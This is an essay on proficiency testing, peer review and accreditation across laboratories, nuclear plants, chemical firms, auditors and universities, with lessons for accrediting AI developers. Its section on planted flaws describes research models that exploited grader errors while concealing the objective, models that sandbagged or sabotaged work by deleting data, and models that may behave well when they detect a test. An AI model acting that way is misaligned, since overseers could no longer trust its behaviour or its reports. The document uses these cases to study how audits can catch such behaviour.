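Testing blood for lead is a simpler case. A testing organization prepares blood with different amounts of lead and determines the correct value for each batch, for instance by having reference laboratories measure it. It then sends five samples to every enrolled laboratory. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories* (1992) requires the laboratory to test them "in the same manner as patients' specimens". The laboratory must return its results by a deadline.

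The organization then compares each result with the correct value. In the 1990s a blood lead result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10%, whichever was greater, according to Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*. An imaginary laboratory might have done as follows:

| Sample | Correct value (µg/dL) | Acceptable range | Laboratory's result | Acceptable? |
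|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1–9 | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | 12 | 8–16 | 11 | Yes |
| 3 | 20 | 16–24 | 26 | No |
| 4 | 38 | 34–42 | 35 | Yes |
| 5 | 60 | 54–66 | 57 | Yes |

The score is the number of acceptable results divided by the number of samples. Here it is 4/5, or 80%, which is the pass mark for most tests, so the laboratory passes even though its first result was 60% too high.

A laboratory that fails two of the year's three rounds, or two in a row, can lose its certification for that kind of test. The rule protects good laboratories from bad luck, but it also protects some poor ones. Suppose a laboratory has an 80% chance of getting each sample right, independently of the others. Its chance of passing a round by getting at least four of five samples right is 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 74%. It would fail two or more rounds in a year only about 17% of the time, despite getting one sample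 in five wrong on average.

The result also depends on how difficult the samples are. *Results of Proficiency Testing for Trichinella in Poland, 2015–2019* covers tests in which laboratories looked for larvae of the parasite *Trichinella* in samples that contained five, three or none. The laboratories were right on about 97% of the samples with five larvae and 92% of those with three, and wrong on about 3% of the empty samples. Without empty samples, a laboratory could get a perfect score by reporting larvae every time.

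### Declared and blind samples

In most proficiency tests the samples are declared, so the laboratory knows they are tests. Blind samples are disguised as patient samples. Parsons and colleagues sent blood from the same batches to up to 42 laboratories as both declared and blind samples. The laboratories got 4.5% of the declared samples wrong and 17.7% of the blind ones. In the first phase, seven of 22 laboratories passed the declared test but scored below 80% on the blind samples. The researchers judged that most of the differences were too small to matter to patients, but two of the seven laboratories had errors large enough to need investigation.

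Laboratories take extra care with declared samples, which explains at least part of the gap. Peterson and Gaensslen cite a survey in which laboratories described testing such samples several times, giving them to a designated analyst or waiting until the instrument was at its best. Averaging four measurements halves the random error, so a laboratory can improve its score considerably without improving its daily work. CLIA requires laboratories to sign a statement that they gave the samples no special treatment.

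The gap between results on declared and blind samples varies. In government drug-testing surveys from 1973 to 1980, laboratories correctly identified 100% of declared samples but between 36% and 60% of blind ones. By the late 1980s, accuracy in another drug-testing programme was 99.2% on declared samples and 97% on blind ones, and laboratories testing for HIV for the US Army scored 100% and 99.6%. Peterson and Gaensslen credit better technology and higher standards. For fungal infections, *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999) found similar error rates on both kinds of sample for the common yeast *Candida albicans*, but higher rates on blind samples of several other species. Some of that difference may have arisen because the declared samples were ideal specimens grown in ideal conditions. The gap is probably widest where the answer depends on an analyst's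 effort and judgement.

Blind samples can also reveal lost reports and mislabelled tubes, which a declared test usually misses. But blind tests are expensive and hard to disguise. Peterson and Gaensslen estimate that a blind test of a forensic DNA laboratory costs between 7 and 50 times as much as a declared one. In the first round of their trial, one laboratory recognized the test, and two of the ten blind cases they prepared were never completed.

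A laboratory can cut the cost by testing itself. The Houston Forensic Science Center mixes blind test cases into its ordinary work in toxicology, firearms, fingerprints and other sections (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). These are in addition to the annual tests that its accreditation requires.

### Theranos and the Washington forensic laboratory

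Theranos, a Californian company, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, but it used its own devices for only a small number of tests and ran most of the others on ordinary commercial machines. Its laboratory had a CLIA certificate, and a state inspector visited in December 2013. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, later wrote that the inspector saw the room with the commercial machines. The company's own devices were in another room, and managers had told staff not to enter or leave it during the visit.

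Theranos also avoided a real proficiency test of its devices. Employees ran test samples on both the company's own devices and commercial machines and got different results, and the company reported those from the commercial machines. When an employee objected, managers replied that ordinary proficiency tests did not suit such new technology. Artificial samples can indeed behave differently in different instruments, but that was a reason to devise another test.

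Federal inspectors came in September 2015, after a former employee complained to their agency, and returned that November. This time they examined the records of Theranos's own devices. They reported serious deficiencies, including one that put patients in immediate jeopardy, and the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016. By then the company had voided two years of results from its devices.

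The public forensic laboratory in Washington, DC, was accredited under ISO/IEC 17025. Its firearms examiners had concluded that cartridge cases from two killings in 2015 came from the same gun. Prosecutors hired independent examiners, who concluded that the cartridge cases came from different guns. The prosecutors then alleged that the laboratory's managers had altered their own staff's conclusions when they reviewed the case. In April 2021 the accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, suspended the laboratory's accreditation, citing evidence that it had deliberately concealed information from the board. The board withdrew the accreditation soon afterwards.

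In both of these notorious cases, routine reviews had left the laboratory in good standing, and the problem came to light because an insider complained or an outsider repeated the work. Two cases are too few to estimate how often inspections fail, but inspectors who depend on an organization to show them around need another source of information.

### Testing an AI developer with a planted flaw

AI developers have evaluation teams that check new models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour before release. An accreditor could read these teams' reports and interview their members. It could also give a team a model with a known flaw, as in a proficiency test, to see whether the team finds it.

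Anthropic ran an exercise like this in 2025, which Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Developers use automated graders to score a model's answers during training, and these scores are sometimes wrong. The researchers trained a model to exploit such errors and to conceal this objective. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers.

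One team's failure is weak evidence that access matters, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a later exercise in which prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

AI systems have since attempted the same puzzle. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings.

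In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, published in January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues came closer to a proficiency test of a developer's real procedure. They trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's actual audits, had two hours to sort them with the help of an automated auditor, and he got all five right. On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarizing thousands of transcripts.

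The researchers made this test fairly easy by not training the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. It was also a declared test, so Bowman knew that some of the models might be saboteurs. The blood lead results are a reason to expect a less careful search during routine work.

A fair test is harder to build for an AI developer than for a laboratory, partly because there is no standard sample. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models. Their AI investigator got ten guesses per model and, averaged across the tools it used, succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. The groups differed only in how the researchers planted the behaviour and trained the model to conceal it, so an accreditor could double a team's score by choosing an easier method. Planted flaws may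 also be easier to find than natural ones, because the extra training tends to leave recognizable traces.

Scoring is difficult too. A laboratory knows it is looking for lead, but an evaluation team has to work out what kind of flaw to look for, and it may find a real one that nobody planted. In Anthropic's test, for example, one of the harmless models gave a false and misleading report in one transcript. The accreditor therefore needs rules for partial answers and false alarms before the test begins. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a good example from medicine, in which the researchers fixed their judging rules before they trained any models, then sealed the list of planted flaws. In all three attempts, their AI auditor noticed that one model had reversed the effect of age on the risk of death. It never noticed a similar reversal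 that involved a disorder of spatial perception and changed the predictions for 18% of patients.

Laboratories receive new test samples several times a year, but a team that has learned what flaw was planted in a frontier model can't be tested on that flaw again. Planting a new one requires access to the model, so some of the developer's staff will have to help and will know about the test. The model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave well.

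An accreditor could deal with some of these problems by choosing the flaw itself and working with a few of the developer's engineers who have no contact with the evaluation team. They would train several versions of a model, some without any planted flaw, and slip one into the team's normal queue. If the team missed an obvious flaw, the accreditor would learn of a weakness that the team's reports would probably not reveal. A pass would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that the team can find the kinds of flaws someone thought to plant. Even so, the experience of laboratories suggests that accreditors of AI developers should test evaluation teams this way, without warning where they can.

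## Review by peers and competitors

An accreditor needs people who know how frontier models behave, whether to plant a flaw in one or to judge how well an evaluation team works. Most of these people work for the companies under review. Universities and hospitals faced a similar shortage of outside experts and let members of the profession judge one another. Peer review has had very different results in other industries. Reviewers from the nuclear industry helped to end a chief executive's career, but one big accounting firm approved the quality controls of another, Enron's auditor, about a month after Enron went bankrupt.

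### The case for and against peers

An operator visiting from another reactor may notice that a crew has stopped reacting to an alarm that should worry them, while an inspector who has never run a reactor is more likely to check only that the alarm works. Plant managers also find it harder to dismiss criticism from someone who does the same job at another plant, and the visitor takes useful ideas back to their own reactor.

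But reviewers who expect to be reviewed themselves have a reason to be lenient, even without an agreement to go easy on each other. They may also share the industry's habits. If every plant tolerates small leaks, a reviewer from another plant probably will too.

Reviewers may instead be too harsh when their employer competes with the organization under review. In 1971, a manager at the leading American maker of a boiler safety device sat on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. The manager helped draft a question to the committee and then the committee's answer, which implied that a device made by Hydrolevel, a small competitor, was unsafe. Hydrolevel lost customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors.

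Reviewers can also favour their whole profession. The Justice Department sued the American Bar Association in 1995, alleging that law school staff had used its accreditation standards to push up their own salaries, and the association settled.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to evaluate their plants. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes this as an unusual step, because the companies oversaw INPO yet gave it "ample authority" to press them for change.

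About every two years, a team of INPO staff and operators on loan from other plants spends roughly two weeks at a site. They watch crews at work and in a simulator, interview staff and study past breakdowns. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and reports to the company's chief executive. Between visits it collects data on equipment and events, which a plant can use to compare itself with the rest of the industry. Jeff Place of INPO says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that either the visits or the data can lead to a formal "area for improvement" if they reveal a large enough gap.

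INPO keeps the grades confidential but shares them with other chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO's first years, describes meetings where INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's results by name. Attendance was mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, the chairman of a company with dozens of power plants, told the same outlet that he was always clear about what was going on at the company's two reactors, but less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

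The companies also had money at stake. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of every American reactor must contribute if an accident at any one of them causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney, an engineer who writes about nuclear regulation, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". The owners insure their plants through a mutual company, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

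Rees thought INPO had succeeded, but he also credited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry, reports that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from peers worked only after the NRC had acted. INPO had criticized the management for years with little effect before the NRC closed the plant in 1987, after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its senior managers were at fault, and the president resigned and the chief executive retired early.

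Emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO was only partly responsible, since the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners earned more when their reactors kept running. But the improvement was large enough to explain why other industries have tried to copy INPO.

INPO's best-known failure came to light in March 2002, when workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, and only a thin stainless-steel liner still held back the cooling water. The damage had grown for years, while rust clogged air filters and staff left acid deposits on the lid from one refuelling to the next. INPO's evaluators visited the plant during those years but did not find the damage.

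The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Its staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC and the peer reviewers from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) both had good reason to be strict, so they probably failed to detect the problem rather than being lenient about it. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* followed in 2004.

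### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt.

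Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, but the codes set no pollution levels. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

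King and Lenox tested whether this changed anything at 3,606 facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They took each facility's reported releases of 246 chemicals and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted the emissions of a typical facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry:

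relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A positive figure meant the facility was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox averaged the figures across each company's facilities to compare the annual progress of members and non-members.

Companies with high emissions for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. That method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. Members' emissions may also have looked higher because they reported them more honestly. The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is therefore weak, but there is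 no sign that it helped.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but after 1990 progress accelerated only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

The chemical association may have suffered from adverse selection, in which the companies most in need of a good reputation are the keenest to join, and moral hazard, in which a company makes less effort after joining because membership already protects it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation and leaves the work to others. An accreditor can limit all three problems if it inspects applicants and removes those that fail, which the chemical association did not do.

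The programme changed after the study. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that a new management system had replaced the codes and that members now needed outside verification of their security (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

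### Audit firms before and after Enron

Investors rely on accounting firms to audit listed companies. From the late 1970s, each large American firm had a competitor review its work every three years. The firm under review chose and paid the competitor, which examined its quality controls and a sample of its audits. A Public Oversight Board supervised the system. Its last chairman, Charles Bowsher, had run the General Accounting Office for 15 years but had earlier been a partner at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

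Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. That year Andersen's client Waste Management admitted that it had overstated its profits by $1.7 billion. Deloitte's next review came out in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Andersen had asked for extra scrutiny because of Enron, and Deloitte added checks of its own, but the review found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. By the end of 2002 Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

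Deloitte was reviewing Andersen's general controls rather than investigating one bad audit, so its conclusion could have been correct for most of Andersen's work. But the assurance was of little use to investors because it did not cover the firm's worst failures.

Congress replaced the system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator. The PCAOB's own staff inspect the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. It publishes the faults that inspectors find in individual audits, but keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. For 2023, PCAOB staff reported that 46% of the audits they examined had serious deficiencies. This figure exaggerates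 how common bad audits are, because staff often pick audits that look risky, but it still contrasts sharply with the clean reports that Andersen received from its peer.

The PCAOB is now easing its demands. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved the amended standard in November, and it takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The board also planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

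Inspection results at the six largest audit firms have improved, according to Cohn's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026). Better audits or more lenient inspections could explain the improvement.

### Shared losses, penalties and a regulator in reserve

| | Nuclear plants (INPO) | Chemical companies (Responsible Care in the 1990s) | Audit firms (until 2002) |
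|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the review | INPO staff and operators from other plants | Each company assessed itself | A competing firm |
| What one member's failure did to the rest | Exposed them to shared damages and tighter rules | Hurt their reputation | Brought them its clients, but cost them self-regulation |
| What a poor result cost | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums | Very little | Usually a letter of recommendations |
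| The regulator's role | The NRC could close a plant | The government enforced pollution laws but not the codes | The SEC could punish auditors but relied on the reviews |

The chemical companies shared a reputation, which Bhopal had damaged, but a company that neglected the industry's codes faced no penalty. Auditors did have a regulator, which fined Andersen $7 million in 2001 over its audits of Waste Management, but audit firms could expect to gain from a competitor's disgrace. The nuclear companies feared a loss that would hurt them all, faced consequences for a bad grade, and knew that the NRC could step in.

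This fits the idea that peers are strict when all of these conditions hold, but three industries are too few to show which condition matters most. The industries also differed in other ways. INPO's reviewers watched people at work, while most members of Responsible Care saw no reviewer. Even strict reviewers can miss serious problems, as they did with the hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse.

### Five to ten rivals

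The small number of frontier AI developers should make cooperation easier. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that large groups need penalties to stop free riding, while in a small group one member may gain enough to act without them. Suppose a precaution costs one company $8 million and saves its industry $60 million in expected losses, spread equally. In an industry of six companies, the company saves $10 million, more than the precaution costs. One of the chemical association's 180 members would save only about $330,000, so it would do better to leave the precaution to others.

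The assumption that the losses would be spread equally is doubtful for AI developers. If a reactor melts down, people who live near other reactors worry about theirs, and most electricity customers can't switch to a rival. If a chatbot leaks private data, its users can move to a competitor the same day. Only a disaster would be likely to hurt every developer, by prompting governments to restrict them all. Even then, the restrictions might spare developers in other countries.

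Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, says in a statement from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) that the worst threats "won't be contained to a single company". This is probably true of the physical harm from a stolen model or a loss of control. It is less certain that commercial harm would spread to other companies, which is what would give one company a selfish reason to be strict with another. Lawmakers could strengthen that reason by making developers help pay for one another's damages, as reactor owners do.

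Several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). This suggests that newcomers do not automatically feel that they share the industry's fate. Most frontier AI developers are more like these start-ups than like an established utility, because they depend on investors and hope to get ahead of their rivals.

Secrecy is another obstacle. James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, gave a slide presentation listing ways nuclear power differs from other industries. Utilities are regional and compete less, they use nearly identical technology, and they have no secrets or intellectual property to protect from one another. An AI developer's training methods can be worth billions of dollars, and an engineer visiting from a rival would return to work knowing them.

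Anthropic and OpenAI partly avoided this problem in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic reported that some OpenAI models were too willing to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer many factual questions. Because the tests covered only released models, neither company needed to see how the other trained them, but neither could assess the other's security or internal testing. To examine those, an accreditor would need its own permanent staff, or former industry employees with no shares in a competitor. Engineers from rival developers could still help with less sensitive subjects, such as how a company handles incident reports.

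### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law matters most when competitors penalize each other. Competitors may generally write safety standards together and hire a neutral body to check compliance. If they also agree to stop dealing with a company that fails the check, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. An agreement to delay new models is riskier because it restricts competition directly. King and Lenox mention antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association was so reluctant to punish its members.

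Developers' lawyers may be more cautious than antitrust law requires. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers consider the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. But in September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company didn't need an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse".

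Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted government guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that the Supreme Court might not let safety benefits excuse a loss of competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

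Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed a narrow exception for sharing information about threats such as model theft, cyberattacks and loss of control. By September 2026 it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source cited by Claims Journal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and boycotts would stay illegal, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office. The exception would therefore help developers learn from one another but would not help them discipline a careless member.

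### The Frontier Model Forum and a planned standards body

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the closest thing AI developers have to a peer body. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and has helped fund outside research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

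This resembles the part of INPO's work in which plants learn from one another's mistakes. But the Forum does not send reviewers into its members' offices, grade the members or report poor results to a regulator. If one member's evaluation team did careless work, the other members would probably learn of it through news reports.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan, relying on reporting by The Information. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Reports have not described how it would enforce any of this.

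The companies' model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and the SEC supervises it and can overturn its decisions. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. For now, the new body would copy FINRA without the government backing that makes expulsion from FINRA so serious. The United States also has no AI regulator with a power comparable to the NRC's power to close a nuclear plant. Because there are so few developers, expelling even one would be drastic.

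Companies agree to general promises more readily than to specific ones. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signed ten principles for responsible AI development in December 2026. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program also began with ten principles, and its members did not become cleaner any faster than their competitors. An accreditor of AI developers should borrow experts from the industry, but the companies should not control its decisions, and it should be able to take an unfavorable decision to a regulator with the power to act.

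## Penalties and public money in universities

An accreditor's decision matters only if someone outside the organization acts on it. Anyone can found an accreditor in the United States, and some sellers of fake degrees have founded their own to make their diplomas look respectable. A college that loses such an accreditor's approval loses nothing else. If the Department of Education recognizes the accreditor, however, the college also loses access to federal student aid. That aid totaled more than $136 billion for over 14 million students in fiscal year 2013, according to GAO's *Education Should Strengthen Oversight of Schools and Accreditors* (2014). Many colleges could not survive without this aid, so they fear losing accreditation, and accreditors hesitate to withdraw it.

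### How a private club became the gate to student aid

American colleges began forming regional associations in the 1880s. The word "college" had no fixed legal meaning, and members wanted to know whose students and credits they could accept. A college outside the associations risked having members turn its students away. This was a modest penalty, but the colleges could apply it without the government's help.

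After the Second World War, the GI Bill paid for veterans' education, and thousands of new trade schools, some of which taught very little, opened to collect the money. When Congress wrote a new version for Korean War veterans in 1952, it told the federal Commissioner of Education to publish a list of accreditors whose judgement the government would trust. The Higher Education Act of 1965 then made accreditation a requirement for student aid in general. This spared the government from building its own inspectorate, but accreditors had not been designed for the job. Student Defense's *Putting Taxpayers and Students First* recounts that a 1991 Senate report called for "major, and in some areas, drastic reform" of student aid, and that Congress strengthened the accreditors' role as gatekeepers for that aid the next year.

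Recognizing an accreditor works much like accrediting a college. The accreditor submits a self-evaluation, and Department of Education staff study it and make a site visit. An advisory committee then holds a second review in public. The House, the Senate and the department each appoint six of its 18 members. A senior official makes the decision, which the accreditor can appeal to the Secretary of Education. Recognition lasts at most five years.

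The law requires accreditors to have standards in ten areas, including student achievement, teaching staff and finances. It forbids the department to dictate what those standards contain, but the department must still decide whether they are effective.

### Medical schools and the Flexner report

Entry to medicine was controlled differently, through state licences to practise. After 1904 the American Medical Association inspected and graded the country's medical schools. It then encouraged the Carnegie Foundation to commission an independent survey from Abraham Flexner, an educator who was not a doctor. Flexner visited all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada, and his 1910 report described the bad ones by name. He wanted only 31 American schools to remain.

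The United States had 162 medical schools in 1906, 131 in 1910 and 95 in 1915, according to the sociologist Paul Starr's *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982). Nearly half of that decline came before Flexner's report could have had any effect. Starr put more weight on money than on the report. Licensing boards were demanding longer courses and proper laboratories, and schools that lived on student fees could not pay for them. In 2008, however, Lynn Miller and Richard Weiss analysed when schools failed between 1870 and 1930 and found that schools did close in response to critical published evaluations, including Flexner's.

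The two explanations are fairly compatible. A bad review does the most damage when students know that a licensing board may reject the school's graduates, and more states were adopting the medical association's verdicts. Flexner's report probably sped up a decline that rising costs and state rules had already started.

Closing weak schools also did harm. Five of the seven medical schools for Black students closed, leaving only Howard and Meharry, the only two Flexner had recommended keeping. Most other medical schools excluded Black applicants at the time.

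The number of closures doesn't show whether accredited schools train better doctors. Marta van Zanten and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the exams that foreign-trained doctors must pass to enter American training programmes. In 2012 they compared candidates from accredited and unaccredited schools in Mexico and the Philippines. Those from accredited schools were generally more likely to pass at the first attempt, though not on every exam. In a 2013 study with a particular focus on the Caribbean, van Zanten and John Boulet also found that accreditation was associated with better results.

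As with hospitals, however, better schools may be more likely to seek accreditation, and they attract stronger students. The candidates were also unusual, because most medical students in these countries never take the American exams. The studies are better evidence that accreditation identifies good schools than that it improves them, though identifying them is still useful to a licensing board or a patient.

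### Penalties for weak finances and weak teaching

GAO tested whether accreditors used their control over access to student aid against the colleges that served their students worst. Between October 2009 and March 2014, accreditors issued at least 984 sanctions to 621 colleges, about 8% of their members. They put 328 colleges on probation and withdrew accreditation from 66, just under 1% of members. Two accreditors sanctioned fewer than 2% of their members, while another sanctioned 41%.

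GAO then modelled how likely accreditors were to withdraw accreditation or impose probation, and compared colleges with the weakest and strongest results. It separated regional accreditors, which mostly oversaw public and non-profit colleges, from national ones, whose members were mostly for-profit.

| Was a penalty likelier at colleges with… | All accreditors | Regional | National |
|---|---|---|---|
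| Weak student outcomes overall? | No | Yes | No |
| Low graduation rates? | No | Yes | No |
| High default rates on student loans? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak finances? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in the table means that GAO found no statistically significant difference, which doesn't prove that none exists. The results for national accreditors are still surprising, because these accreditors often set numerical minimums for student outcomes. Regional accreditors usually let each college define its own academic standards, yet their penalties followed outcomes more closely. Numerical standards evidently do little unless accreditors enforce them.

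Accreditors told GAO that academic quality was harder to judge than finances. A college's accounts contain widely accepted signs of trouble, but the official graduation rate covers only first-time, full-time students, which leaves out much of the student body at a community college. Accreditors may also press a college to improve its teaching without imposing a formal penalty, and GAO's comparison would not count this.

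Checking finances protects students from a college that runs out of money halfway through their course. But a solvent college can teach badly for years, and GAO suspected that accreditors were approving financially strong colleges despite weak student outcomes.

### The accreditor of Corinthian and ITT Tech

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) accredited two large for-profit chains, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Tech. Corinthian collapsed in 2015 and ITT Tech in 2016, leaving tens of thousands of students without a college. The government later cancelled nearly $4 billion in loans held by former ITT Tech students, according to Higher Ed Dive.

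Both chains closed after the Department of Education restricted their federal student aid, not because ACICS withdrew its approval. In 2014 the department began holding back Corinthian's aid payments for 21 days, and the delay was enough to cause a cash crisis. In 2016 it barred ITT Tech from enrolling new students with federal aid, and the company closed within two weeks. The department could stop the money directly, but it relied on ACICS to judge quality, and ACICS had kept both chains eligible.

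The department withdrew its recognition of ACICS in December 2016. At the time, ACICS oversaw 237 institutions with about 361,000 students, and its colleges had received $4.76 billion in federal aid in 2015, according to Local 10's *Accreditor of for-profit colleges loses federal recognition* (2022). ACICS sued, and a judge ordered the department to consider new evidence. Betsy DeVos, the education secretary in the first Trump administration, restored recognition in 2018.

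In 2020 *USA Today* investigated Reagan National University in South Dakota, which ACICS had accredited, and found no evidence of students or teachers there. In early 2021, U.S. Department of Education staff and the department's advisory committee both recommended that it stop recognizing ACICS. The department made the final decision to do so in August 2022, according to its *Termination of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools*. ACICS (2022) maintained that it had substantially complied with the recognition criteria, but chose to dissolve rather than appeal.

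Almost six years passed between the first final decision and the second. Some of that delay came from giving ACICS a fair hearing, and some from a change of government. The department also had to avoid punishing students because their college had chosen a bad accreditor, so it gave the colleges 18 months to find another. In 2022 it attached conditions, requiring the colleges to limit new enrolment, prepare plans for students to finish elsewhere and post financial guarantees, which were larger for riskier colleges.

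### Why smaller penalties help

A college that depends on federal aid will probably close if it loses accreditation. Students may lose credits and a town may lose its largest employer, so withdrawing accreditation harms many of the people the accreditor is supposed to protect. One accreditor's representative told GAO that policymakers complained of too few withdrawals, while the public in the affected region thought each one was too harsh. The colleges that lost accreditation were mostly small and for-profit. That may reflect their quality, but closing a small college also provokes less opposition.

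Colleges know this, which weakens the threat. Its deterrent effect depends roughly on the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of the penalty × its size

Suppose a college receives $50 million a year in student aid, and an accreditor would withdraw accreditation, and with it the aid, in only one of every hundred cases of serious fault. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. If the accreditor could instead withhold a tenth of the aid, and did so in half of all cases, the expected loss would be $2.5 million, five times as much. The smaller penalty would deter more because the accreditor would be more willing to use it.

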